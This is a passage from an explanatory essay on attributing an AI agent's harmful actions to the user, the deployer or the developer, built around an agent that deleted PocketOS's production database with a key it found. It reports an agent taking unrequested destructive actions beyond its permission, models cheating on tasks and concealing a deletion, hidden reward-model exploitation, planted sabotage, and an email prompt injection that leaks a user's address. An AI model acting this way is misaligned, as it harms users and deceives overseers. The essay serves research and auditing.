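
Reusing the original randomness also requires a record of where each random number came from. Each number must depend only on the run and the step, not on the order in which the software generates the numbers. Otherwise one extra model call in the replay would shift all the later numbers, and the investigator would unknowingly be using fresh randomness. Building this in at the start takes almost no work, but nobody can add it after an incident.

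Even the same random number doesn't guarantee the same token once the text has changed. A common sampling method lays all the tokens along a line from 0 to 1, gives each a length equal to its probability, and picks the one where the random number falls. If a token near the start of the line becomes slightly more probable, the boundaries of all the later ones move. Mahale simulated two sets of probabilities that differed by 18%. In one simulation with 32 possible tokens, this method chose the same token from both sets only 41% of the time, and with 100,000 tokens the agreement could fall below 1%. A method called maximal coupling reached 82%, the theoretical maximum, whatever the number of tokens. But it needs the original probabilities at every draw, and these take up the most storage of anything on Mahale's list. Without them, replay is still possible but less precise.

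The record also has to be kept and remain accessible. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep technical documentation for ten years, but logs for just six months at minimum, and only if the logs are under their control. In a product like Cursor, the deployer, the developer and the cloud host may each hold part of the run's record. Mahale therefore asks for a shared identifier and a statement of who holds which part.

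OpenClaw's transcripts meet the first three requirements fairly well, but they lack the full input to the model, which every replay needs. Nobody has yet shown that a complete record would be enough in practice. Mahale planned an experiment to test whether the steps that monitoring tools emphasise, such as those that took longest or produced the most text, are the ones that changed the outcome. The experiment needed access to a working regulated system, which wasn't available, so Mahale published the plan without results.

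### Ranking earlier text without a replay

Replaying a long run many times is expensive, and outsiders often can't do it at all. Several research groups have instead tried to find the earlier text that best explains an action. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, call this "agentic attribution". They reveal the record to the model one piece at a time and measure how much each piece raises the probability of the action the agent eventually took:

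gain(i) = log P(action | pieces 1 to i) − log P(action | pieces 1 to i − 1)

If an email raises an action's probability from 1% to 50%, its gain is the natural log of 50, or about 3.9. The method then removes one sentence at a time from the highest-scoring pieces to find which sentences the action depended on. It also measures how probable the action is given each sentence alone.

In one case from Qian and colleagues, a customer asked about a delayed shipment and the agent issued a refund. The analysis pointed to a stored memory that earlier refunds had earned high ratings. In another, a user asked an agent to read the latest email about a project, and the email contained an instruction to send the user's address to a stranger. The email scored highest, and within it the injected instruction scored highest. A user could reasonably cite such a result to show that the text behind the leak came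 from a third party. But Qian and colleagues tested the method on only eight runs, all of which they had designed.

Larger tests have given less encouraging results. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, collected 1,351 runs and marked the main cause of one action in each. Revealing the record piece by piece put the marked cause first in 36.9% of cases. Removing one piece at a time from the full record did better, at 53.7%. The two methods also failed on different kinds of behaviour:

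| Behaviour to explain | Revealing pieces in order | Removing one piece |
|---|---|---|
| Action that served the user's task | 62.1% | 37.2% |
| Unsafe action | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 15.4% | 69.7% |

An analyst who wanted a particular answer could therefore choose the method that gave it. Removal probably does badly on ordinary tasks because later steps restate the user's request, so deleting the original changes little. It found the marked cause 85.2% of the time when the cause came immediately before an unsafe action, but only 36.8% of the time when it was further back. User instructions often come near the beginning of a run, so removal could make them look less important than they were.

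The benchmark also assumes that every action has exactly one main cause. This makes scoring possible but excludes the joint causes that make these disputes difficult. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of their runs have other plausible explanations.

*Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an attribution method that takes the auditor's question as an input. Suppose an airline's agent cancels a reservation. If an auditor asks why the agent was allowed to cancel, the answer is a passage in the airline's policy, but if the auditor asks where the reservation number came from, the answer is the customer's message. A method that ranks everything by general importance mixes these two answers together. Asking about the reservation number is also a direct way to investigate the informational sense of "came from".

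The benchmark contains 1,396 such questions about the policy behind an action, the source of a detail, the spread of a failure or the origin of unsafe behaviour. Three small open models each read the record, compare the actual action with an alternative that lacks the detail in question, and calculate which earlier words most affect the choice between them. The system then gives extra weight to words related to the auditor's question. If all three models identify the same source, the system accepts it. Otherwise, another model chooses among their top candidates. On 1,041 questions reserved for testing, the system found the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best frontier model tested, when it was asked directly.

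The better system still got the source wrong in more than a third of cases. Finding the step that made a run fail is harder. Liu and colleagues also tried their method on an existing benchmark called Who&When, where it found the exact step in 23.8% of the automatically generated cases and 15.5% of the hand-written ones. Asking GPT-4o in various ways had found the step in 13.5% to 16.6% of the automatically generated cases, below the 19.1% expected from guessing.

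These percentages measure agreement with annotations. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.6 proposed the annotations and people checked them, with two reviewers agreeing on 97.2% of the cases they both examined. The annotations reflect what a careful reader would regard as the source, and nobody altered the agent's computation to confirm that it had used that text. The small models that rank the text are separate from the model that acted, and some of them outscored the acting model at explaining its own behaviour. Liu and colleagues state that their method traces the visible history rather than causes inside the model, and that it doesn't assign responsibility.

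Qian and colleagues do measure how the acting model's probabilities change with the text, which is stronger evidence about that model. But they also attribute the action to parts of the record, and a habit from training isn't in the record. These methods will therefore always attribute the action to some text, even if the model would have done the same thing given almost any text.

### Replaying the deletion

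The published evidence on the PocketOS deletion doesn't settle the order of the agent's steps. According to a summary on bubbles.town, the agent hit a credential mismatch, decided to fix it by deleting a volume, and only then looked for a key. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* warns that some of the details come from the chatbot's own account. The full trajectory, if it survives, would show whether the agent decided to delete the volume before it found the key.

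A replay could then show when the deletion became likely. Besides the materials for rerunning the whole task, an investigator would need the trajectory and access to the same version of Opus 4.6. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, note that hidden state, irreversible operations and changing outside services all limit what someone can replay from text alone. Suppose the investigator had everything and restarted the run from three points. The results might follow either of these invented patterns:

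| Restart the run just after | Deletions in case A | Deletions in case B |
|---|---|---|
| The credential error | 2% | 90% |
| The decision to delete a volume | 95% | 95% |
| The discovery of the key | 97% | 97% |

In case A, the agent usually responded to the error in another way. It decided to delete by an unlikely chance, and that decision made the deletion almost certain. In case B, the deletion was already likely when the error appeared, so the explanation must be mostly in what all the continuations shared, namely the model, the instructions, the files and the error.

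Restarting partway through can also save a lot of work. To have a 95% chance of seeing a deletion that happens once in 500 full runs, an investigator needs about 1,500 runs. If the deletion happens in one out of five continuations after the credential error, 14 continuations are enough. However, restarting after the error leaves out any influence the instruction had on whether the agent reached it.

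Even if the replay identifies the decision to delete as the step that mattered, it doesn't show whether that decision came from PocketOS, Anysphere or Anthropic. The model made the decision using weights Anthropic had trained, after reading PocketOS's instruction, Anysphere's system prompt and an error message. Redrawing the decision keeps all of these the same, so it can't separate their effects.

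The investigator could also try Shah's other changes, such as editing PocketOS's instruction or Cursor's system prompt and continuing from the credential error, or removing the key from the file. If the agent had already decided to delete the volume before it found the key, removing the key might prevent the deletion without changing the decision. Of the five changes, switching to another model comes closest to testing the developer's contribution. The switch has to come before the decision, because a new model that takes over later and deletes the volume may only be following a plan that Opus 4.6 wrote.

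## Evidence from inside the model

Even when replaying a run identifies the decisive step, it can't separate the influences on that step. Examining the model's activations might, because they are where the model combined everything it had read.

A language model keeps a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation, for each token it reads. It revises these lists in a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention copies information from earlier positions to later ones, and other parts of the layer transform the result. The list at the last position determines the probability of each possible next token. An instruction can therefore affect a much later command directly, when attention copies information from the instruction, or indirectly, when the model reads its own earlier text that the instruction influenced.

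### Reading the activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about a model's behaviour or input from an activation h. The usual kind computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. Researchers fit w and b on examples with known answers, leave the model itself unchanged, and test the probe on new examples.

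Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied a small web-browsing agent that tried to use page elements that didn't exist, such as buttons and search boxes, in 32.6% of its 2,071 actions. They applied a probe to the last token of the prompt, before the agent had written anything. In comparisons between an invented action and a valid one, the probe scored the invented action higher about 80% of the time. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes similar probes that estimate, before a tool call, whether the model needs a tool and how risky the call is.

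A probe can find information that the model never uses. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave models a system prompt and a user message with incompatible demands, such as answering in JSON and answering in plain prose. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of trials. A probe predicted with 97% accuracy which instruction a model would follow, but a classifier given only the type of conflict and the style of the wording reached 80%.

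The researchers then tried to change the outcome by adding a probe's direction to the model's activations as it wrote. On four of the conflicts, the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised obedience to the system prompt from 13.2% to 15.6%. An average of four other probes' directions raised it to 53.0%. So a very accurate probe can be a poor guide to what causes an action. If an expert testified that a probe had detected the user's request just before a deletion, that would show only that information about the request was available to the model at that point.

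Sparse autoencoders don't need a question chosen in advance. They approximate an activation as a sum of fixed directions, called features, of which only a few are active at once:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction and each f is that direction's strength, which is usually zero. Someone then labels a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. The developer would cite a feature labelled "request to delete" if it was active just before a deletion, and a user would cite one labelled "unauthorised access". But the label is an interpretation, and the features depend on the text the autoencoder learned from. When Aghzal and colleagues applied an existing autoencoder to the web agent, the features that best distinguished invented actions from valid ones had no evident connection to browsing.

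### Changing the activations

Activation patching tests whether an activation matters by replacing it. An investigator runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies an activation from the first run into the second, and measures how far the output moves back. Suppose a score measures how strongly a model prefers deleting a volume to asking the user first. The score is 4 with the original instruction (the clean run) and 0 with a harmless one (the corrupted run). When the investigator copies one component's clean activation into the corrupted run, it rises to 3:

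restored effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (3 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 75%

The runs differed only in the instruction, so this component can carry much of the instruction's influence on the choice. If the runs had differed in the system prompt instead, the same calculation would measure the deployer's influence.

Another component further along the same route might also restore 75%, so the figure is not this component's share of the responsibility. The figure also depends on the scale. If the score is the natural logarithm of the odds of deletion, and the model must either delete or ask, the chance of deletion is 98.2% in the clean run, 50% in the corrupted run and 95.3% after patching. Measured in probabilities, the same component restores 94% of the effect.

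Aghzal and colleagues used patching to find which part of the input led their agent to write "Search", a common beginning for an invented element. When they added noise to the user's task description, the probability of "Search" was 0.67. When they added noise to the list of actions available on the page instead, the probability was 0.33, and restoring a clean activation in a late layer raised it by 0.36. In this test, the invented element depended far more on the website than on the wording of the task, but they couldn't identify which property of the list was responsible.

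An attribution graph is meant to map the whole computation behind one output token. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model released in 2024. They first trained a "replacement model", which approximates parts of the original with 30 million features. For a given prompt, the graph has a node for each active feature and an arrow wherever one feature influences another. "Error nodes" stand for what the replacement model does not reproduce. The researchers remove the weakest nodes, group similar features, and check the result by suppressing features in the original model.

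For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes.

### Working backwards from the user's answer

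One of those cases bears directly on the dispute between user and developer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and the prompt said that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate that cosine directly, but it wrote steps in which the cosine came out as 0.8. The true value is about 0.755 (in radians).

In the graph, the features for the user's 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 fed into features for dividing 4 by 5, which led to the 0.8. The model had worked backwards from the user's answer to an intermediate value that would produce it. Suppressing these features made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's working changed to reach the new one.

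The 0.8 came from the user in two senses. The user's message supplied the information, and a different message would have produced a different number. But the instruction didn't entail that answer, since a competent assistant could have calculated the cosine properly or said that it couldn't. The model introduced the choice to make up a value that fit. The graph also doesn't explain why the model used the hint, because it takes the original model's attention patterns as given instead of tracing their causes. That is the step a user would most want to attribute to the developer's training.

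A similar finding about an agent would have the same limits. Suppose a graph of the PocketOS deletion led back to a phrase in the instruction such as "clean up staging". If interventions supported this, the graph would be good evidence that the phrase contributed to the command, but not that the phrase entailed a deletion.

A graph with no path from the instruction would be weaker evidence for the user, since the path might run through attention or an error node. Lindsey and colleagues similarly say that a safety audit that fails to find a problem should change anyone's mind only modestly.

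### The prompt or stored knowledge

A narrower question is whether a detail in an output came from text the model was given or from its weights. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) gives the example of Air Canada, which was liable after its chatbot told a customer about a refund rule that didn't exist. A test that could distinguish the two sources might have shown that the rule didn't come from the airline's policy.

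To train such a test on examples with a known source, they took passages from Wikipedia and checked whether a model could supply a particular name without seeing the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage so that the model had to recall it; otherwise, they left the name in so that the model had to read it. Probes trained on the resulting activations scored up to 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Classifiers that saw only the text scored about 0.66, so the text revealed part of the answer but not most of it. The probes were also at least 92% accurate on two other sets of questions.

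The probes did worse when a passage contained the right answer in an unrelated context, with the best probe's score falling to 0.72. When the model knew the answer and the passage also supplied it, the probe attributed 87% of the answers to the passage, but nobody knows the right attribution in those cases, and real disputes will often be like them. The method also covers only names and similar facts, and each model needs its own probe.

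In the PocketOS case, the agent must have read the deleted volume's identifier somewhere, since it was specific to PocketOS. The agent could have learned the form of the volumeDelete command from documentation it read during the run or from training. Even if a probe showed that the form came from training, this would only mean that the model knew how to delete a volume. It could have learned that from Railway's public documentation without acquiring any habit of deleting things unasked.

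Agents also pass details from one tool to the next. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) describes a probe that identifies which earlier tool result supplied a detail in a later call. This could help trace a key or a file path, although the transcript often shows the same thing. When the researchers patched the relevant activations, the agent still chose the same tool, so the information the probe found had no demonstrated effect on that choice.

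### Which party wrote the text

If models keep a reliable internal record of who wrote each piece of text, an investigator might be able to use it to tell whose words an agent was acting on. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such a record by placing the same message in a conversation three times, as the model's own, as the user's, and as part of the system prompt. In 13 of 25 open-weight models, the activations clearly distinguished the model's own message from the other two. Seven of those 13 could also correctly say that they had written it, while none of the other 12 could.

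The researchers then edited this internal mark in six models. When they gave a model's own message the mark of a user's message, without changing the words, the model almost always stopped recognising the message as its own. In some models, the edit also changed how they played a guessing game in which their role depended on who had written an earlier message. So these models use a representation of who wrote a text when they choose what to do.

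Most of these models distinguish the user's messages from the system prompt much less sharply than they distinguish the user's messages from their own. This is a problem for attribution, because a dispute between a user and a deployer depends on the first distinction. Among the seven models that recognised their own messages, relabelling a user message as the model's own typically changed the next-token predictions about five times as much as relabelling it as the system's.

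*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models identify the source of a text more by its style than by its official label. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) separated some of the cues models use by giving 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions and changing only how the text arrived. Of the replies that followed either instruction, 72% to 95% followed the first when both were in the same message, but only 23% to 63% did when they were in separate messages.

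They also compared a policy placed in the real system prompt with the same policy placed in a user message and labelled as the operator's, both at the start of the conversation. In tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, the policy prevailed less often when it was in the real system prompt, by 6 to 49 percentage points across every model and setting they tested. An agent that follows the user against the deployer's rules may therefore be responding to where and how the words appeared, with little regard for who had the authority to write them.

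### CHIVE

The best test of whether reading activations helps to explain ordinary behaviour comes from Karvonen and colleagues, at Anthropic and its fellowship programme. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), first finds surprising behaviours and establishes their causes by editing prompts:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots, and about 9% include tools or a system prompt.
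2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags any unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them.
3. It then runs 10 to 15 experiments. Each one edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and counts the behaviour again.
4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B was explaining a piece of code with a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 answers, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. When the investigator changed only the parameter names, to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had caused it.

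Some of the explanations identify which party was the likely source of the action. One model invented a file name for a tool call because of a system prompt rule to respond with "NO other text". Without that rule, it pointed out that the file was missing. Another model replaced a user's data with a sine wave when converting code to MATLAB. It plotted sine waves in other MATLAB tasks too, but never in R or JavaScript, so the replacement looks like a habit from training. An investigation cost about $2 in fees, so cost is unlikely to prevent a party from running one.

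Karvonen and colleagues then turned the experiments into a prediction test. Each question described a behaviour and a prompt edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, they counted a claim as true only if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as false only if it was at most 15. For Gemma this left 1,294 claims. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the probability that each claim was true, either from the transcript alone or with up to five uses of one tool:

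- an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words
- a sparse autoencoder with labelled features

None of the tools helped. On the usual measure of how well a predictor separates true claims from false ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, adding a tool changed the score by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the settings, and none of these differences was distinguishable from zero. Results were similar for a second model under study, and with predictors from OpenAI and Google. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night looking for better ways to use the tools, but it found none.

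The tools' outputs influenced the predictions, but the gains and losses cancelled out. For randomNum, the natural-language autoencoder's output described the model as probably generating a number "between min and max", which pointed to the right cause. Other outputs were misleading. The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which the predictor could already see in the transcript, but they rarely connected the two. Among the claims whose edit changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions identified the relevant part of the prompt as the cause of the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases.

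In a dispute about an agent, this is a good reason to distrust an expert who reads its activations and says what made it act. The expert's conclusion should at least be compared with that of someone who read only the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues note that most of the interpretability case studies in developers' published model reports lack this comparison, and they recommend treating causal claims from interpretability tools as suggestive until someone tests them by intervention.

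The result doesn't show that all internal evidence is useless. The test excluded patching and steering, because a predictor that could change the model's activations would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. It also favoured behaviours with simple causes in the prompt, and it studied models much weaker than Opus 4.6. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier audits of models with deliberately planted quirks. Developers also often use them to support a different kind of claim, such as that a model "knew" it was hiding something, and there may be no clean prompt edit that tests such a claim.

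But such a claim often implies a causal one. If Anthropic argued that its model had regarded using the key as legitimate, this would be reassuring mainly because it suggests the model wouldn't have used a key it regarded as forbidden. The activations alone would be weak evidence for that.

The researchers also trained two models to predict how prompt edits would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially and came close to Opus 4.8. But in a separate comparison, a model predicted its own behaviour only as well as a different model trained on the same data about it. This result doesn't support the idea that a model has special access to the causes of its own actions.

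### From one output to a long run

Most of these methods explain a single output from a fixed input. In *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues argue that the methods rely on three assumptions that often fail for agents.

The first is that a few components or stretches of text are responsible. In their web agent, the best adjustment to particular components corrected only 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones. Steering along a probe's direction corrected 85% and spoiled 7%. But when they presented the actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a common data format, the share corrected fell to 58%. The direction had partly encoded the format of the page, so an investigator couldn't assume it would mean the same thing in another company's product.

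The second assumption is that the investigator can compare two nearly identical runs. After each action, an agent sees a new page and has a longer history, so two runs soon have little in common. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create matched pairs by removing the agent's chosen action from the list. The agent invented an element in only 38% of these cases. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same detail earlier in the run, so it could recover the detail from its history even when noise hid it in the current list.

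The outcome of an agent's action also depends on systems outside the model. A computation that was harmless yesterday can be destructive today because a website has changed. If Railway had been set up to ask for confirmation after receiving the deletion command, PocketOS's agent would have computed the same command, but the database might have survived. Analyzing the model's activations could not reveal that difference.

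An investigator can partly avoid the second problem if a replay has already identified the decisive step. Freezing the text at that point and analysing only the next output gives patching a fixed input again. This explains how the model got from that text to the action, but not how the earlier text, some of which the model wrote, came about.

### The same weights carry out every instruction

Suppose all these technical problems were solved, and Anthropic could identify exactly which features and connections in Opus 4.6 produced the volumeDelete command. If PocketOS had explicitly asked for the volume to be deleted, the same weights would have produced the same command, probably through many of the same features. Anthropic would be about as likely to find those features whether or not PocketOS had asked for the deletion, so finding them wouldn't show whether the instruction came from PocketOS.

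This objection is right about the part of the mechanism that writes the command, but the earlier parts may differ. If the user requested the deletion, the route should begin at the user's words. If the agent introduced it, the route might begin at the credential error and run through a general tendency to remove obstacles. Lindsey and colleagues found that some features tied to a trained-in goal were active in every test conversation, whatever its subject, a pattern one would expect if the source were a habit rather than the request.

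An investigator could look for such a difference by collecting runs of the same model in which users plainly asked for a deletion and runs in which they plainly didn't. A probe trained on these runs might learn to recognise whether the model was treating a deletion as requested. The investigator could measure the probe's errors on new runs before applying it to the disputed one. Editing the prompt couldn't isolate this representation, so the investigator could then edit the activations to see whether it affected the action. Li and colleagues did something similar with their mark for the model's own messages.

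That would be better evidence than the transcript, but it would show only how the model interpreted the instruction. If the model misread it, the action would still be an introduced choice, not an entailed action, as with Kimi's workaround on the coding job. The finding could still matter in a defective design claim, where it would be worse for Anthropic if Opus 4.6 had treated the deletion as unrequested and gone ahead anyway.

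## Tracing a tendency back to the developer's training

If Opus 4.6 deleted the PocketOS volume because of a general tendency to remove obstacles, that tendency should also appear in unrelated runs. A tendency here means how often a model takes a kind of action across many instructions. Once investigators find one, they can ask what in the model's training produced it.

### Comparing users, products and models

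If an agent takes the same unrequested action for thousands of people who make unrelated requests, no single request can explain it. But everyone who uses the same coding product also shares its system prompt, which could cause the action, so an investigator has to compare different products as well as different users.

| Where the action keeps occurring | Likely source |
|---|---|
| With one user's instructions, whichever model runs them | The user |
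| Throughout one product, but not when other products use the same model | The deployer |
| In every product that uses one model, but not with other models | The developer |
| With nearly every model and product | Something developers have in common, or the task itself |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how often models cheat without being asked to. It counts a run as cheating if the model leaves the scope of the task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit, so the instructions rule out all the behavior it counts. An automatic monitor checks the trajectories and probably misses some cases, so the resulting rates are lower bounds.

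The widest published comparison is *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026. It runs 20 models through the same 25 scenarios and reports how often each one cheats to complete an ordinary task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the high end, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. One scenario closely resembles PocketOS. In it, an agent that had to clear room in a shared build cache removed a file of about 9 GB, although another team was still using it, and didn't report the deletion.

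Gray Swan repeated each scenario variant five times. If that means 125 runs per model, Astra's 0.8% is a single run. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the exact order of the best models means little. But neither chance nor the instructions, which were the same for every model, can explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

Reinforcement learning is a likelier explanation for the gap than Google wanting its model to cheat. It makes any behaviour that earns a high score more probable, including tricks that fool the scoring, whether or not anyone at the company notices. Google also made Gemini 4 Neon, and it would be strange for the company to want cheating in one product and not the other. A design defect claim doesn't require intent. A user harmed by Flash could point to Neon as a safer alternative design, but if Neon came later, Google could reply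 that the alternative didn't exist yet.

Comparing models can also understate the developer's contribution. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 hacking exercises under three versions of the instructions, and all but one cheated under the standard version. Stricter instructions reduced the cheating but didn't end it. If nearly every model has a habit, switching models will hardly change the outcome, even though training may have produced the habit in all of them. The user's lawyer would then need evidence about the training itself.

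### Dating a habit to a stage of training

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Giving each checkpoint the same test can show when a behaviour began. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, did this for the things chatbots write about themselves, such as denials that they are conscious. She tested two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo 2, with the same 40 items at 66 pretraining checkpoints, and again after each of three published stages of OLMo 2's post-training. The first stage trained the model to imitate example conversations, the second trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and the third used reinforcement learning to produce the released assistant.

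During pretraining, OLMo learned to write about chatbots but seldom wrote as one. At the last pretraining checkpoint, it produced about 6 continuations in which an AI described itself in the first person for every 100 that referred to an AI in the third person. The released assistant produced 195 for every 100. The rate of first-person AI language levelled off early in pretraining and stayed flat over trillions of tokens, although Šekrst had expected the denials to build up because OLMo's web text already contained chatbot transcripts.

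Šekrst then counted phrases in the training text. "As an AI language model" never occurred in Pythia's pretraining corpus, and occurred 0.28 times per billion tokens in a close substitute for OLMo's. In the example conversations, it occurred roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion tokens. Šekrst argues that every sentence in a curated instruction set is there because of a decision, whereas nobody can say why a particular sentence is in a pretraining corpus, because nobody picked it.

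A developer's decision to include a sentence in its training data is useful to a claimant, because a court can attribute a decision to a company. But the decision may have been about a whole dataset. Curators often accept conversations in bulk, sometimes including ones that another company's model wrote, and may never have read the sentence. That would support a claim that the developer screened its data carelessly better than a claim that it chose the behaviour.

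A trace also has to follow the original conditions closely. When Šekrst told the model to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious in 3 of 25 answers after the first stage, but in 19 of 25 in the released version. Something after the example conversations must have caused most of that increase. When she left out the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak, most of the trained self-description disappeared. An investigator who tested an agent's habit in a different format could wrongly conclude that training had not produced it.

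Anthropic could run such a trace on Opus 4.6 by testing each saved checkpoint with a staged credential error. Suppose the model took a stray key in 1% of runs after learning from example conversations and in 20% after reinforcement learning. The habit would then have come mainly from tasks and rewards that Anthropic selected, and much less from the public internet. PocketOS couldn't run this test because it has neither the checkpoints nor the data. Šekrst's models are much smaller than Opus 4.6, with at most 1.4 billion weights, and she treats each model family as needing its own study.

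### Recovering a cause that someone planted

Nobody knows the origin of most of a model's habits, so it is hard to tell how often investigators identify it correctly. To test this, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask others to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in a reward model, an AI system that scores answers during training. They also trained it to hide this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what to look for. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not find it.

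Human teams can play this game only once, so Anthropic built AI agents that can repeat it and described them in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. An agent working alone found the objective 13% of the time, and often failed because it got stuck on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to success. In one run, the agent used interpretability to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing. Anthropic developed the agents on this same game, so these rates may overstate how well they would do on other audits.

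*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) broadened the test to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. An AI investigator could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's usual pre-release audit on models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it.

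| Investigator | Access | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Three human teams | Weights and training data | 3 of 3 |
| One human team | Messages only | 0 of 1 |
| One Anthropic agent | Messages, interpretability, training data | 13% |
| Many Anthropic agents, pooled | The same | 42% |
| *AuditBench* investigator | Messages only | 35.5% |
| *AuditBench* investigator | Messages, plus a tool that makes the model continue varied plain texts | 58.0% |
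| Human with an auditing agent | Anthropic's usual audit methods | 3 of 3 open saboteurs |

The rows come from different games, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Within *AuditBench*, success depended heavily on how the behaviour was trained into the model. The investigators averaged 51.3% on the easiest models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned it from examples and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. Interpretability tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models but slightly lowered it on models with the stronger training against confessing.

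Premise 3 needs measured error rates, and these are among the few available for this kind of investigation. However, nobody knows which of the test models a real one resembles. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that emerge diffusely from ordinary training. There is also very little evidence about false alarms. The audit flagged neither of the two harmless models that Treutlein and colleagues included, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

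In a lawsuit, the parties would already know the behaviour, which makes the search easier in one way. But *AuditBench* only requires naming the behaviour correctly, which doesn't explain how the model acquired it. PocketOS would need to know which part of the training led to the deletion.

### Attributing an output to training examples

Training-data attribution tries to answer that directly, by estimating how an output would change if a training example had counted for more or less. The standard tool is the influence function, which statisticians developed long before language models. Let f be the log-probability of the disputed action, and L(z) the model's error on training example z. Giving z slightly more weight changes f in proportion to

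influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

∇L(z, θ) shows how changing each of the model's weights would affect its error on z, and ∇f shows how it would affect the action's log-probability. H describes how sharply the average training error curves around the final weights, and so how far an extra example could move them. For a model with a single weight, where ∇f = 3, H = 4 and ∇L(z) = −2, the influence is −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5. With 1,000 training examples, one more copy of z would raise the action's log-probability by about 1.5/1,000, or 0.0015.

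A real model has billions of weights, so nobody can write down H in full. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used an approximation that worked on models with up to 52 billion weights. When a large model wrote that it didn't want to be shut down, the most influential texts included science fiction about AI systems that wanted to survive. Influence was usually spread over many texts, so an agent's habit may have no single source. They studied only pretraining, and an agent's habits may owe more to later stages of training. Reinforcement learning is harder to fit into the formula, because the model generates much of its own training text and nobody supplies a correct answer for each example.

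The proper way to check accuracy is to remove some training data, retrain the model, and compare the result with the prediction. Ilyas and Engstrom noted in *MAGIC* (2025) that existing methods for large models often produce estimates that correlate only weakly with the actual results. Their own method made almost perfect predictions, but on small training runs in which they could retrace every step. Applying it to a frontier model would require the developer's full training record and an enormous amount of computation.

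Searching the training data for similar text takes much less computation, but it can mislead. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang et al., 2024) compared keyword search with an influence method on a model with eight billion weights. Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated a fact, while the influence method was better at finding passages that had affected the model's answer, and these were often different passages. So if PocketOS's expert found a training example in which an agent deletes a volume with a borrowed key, the jury might find it striking, but the example could have had almost no effect on Opus 4.6.

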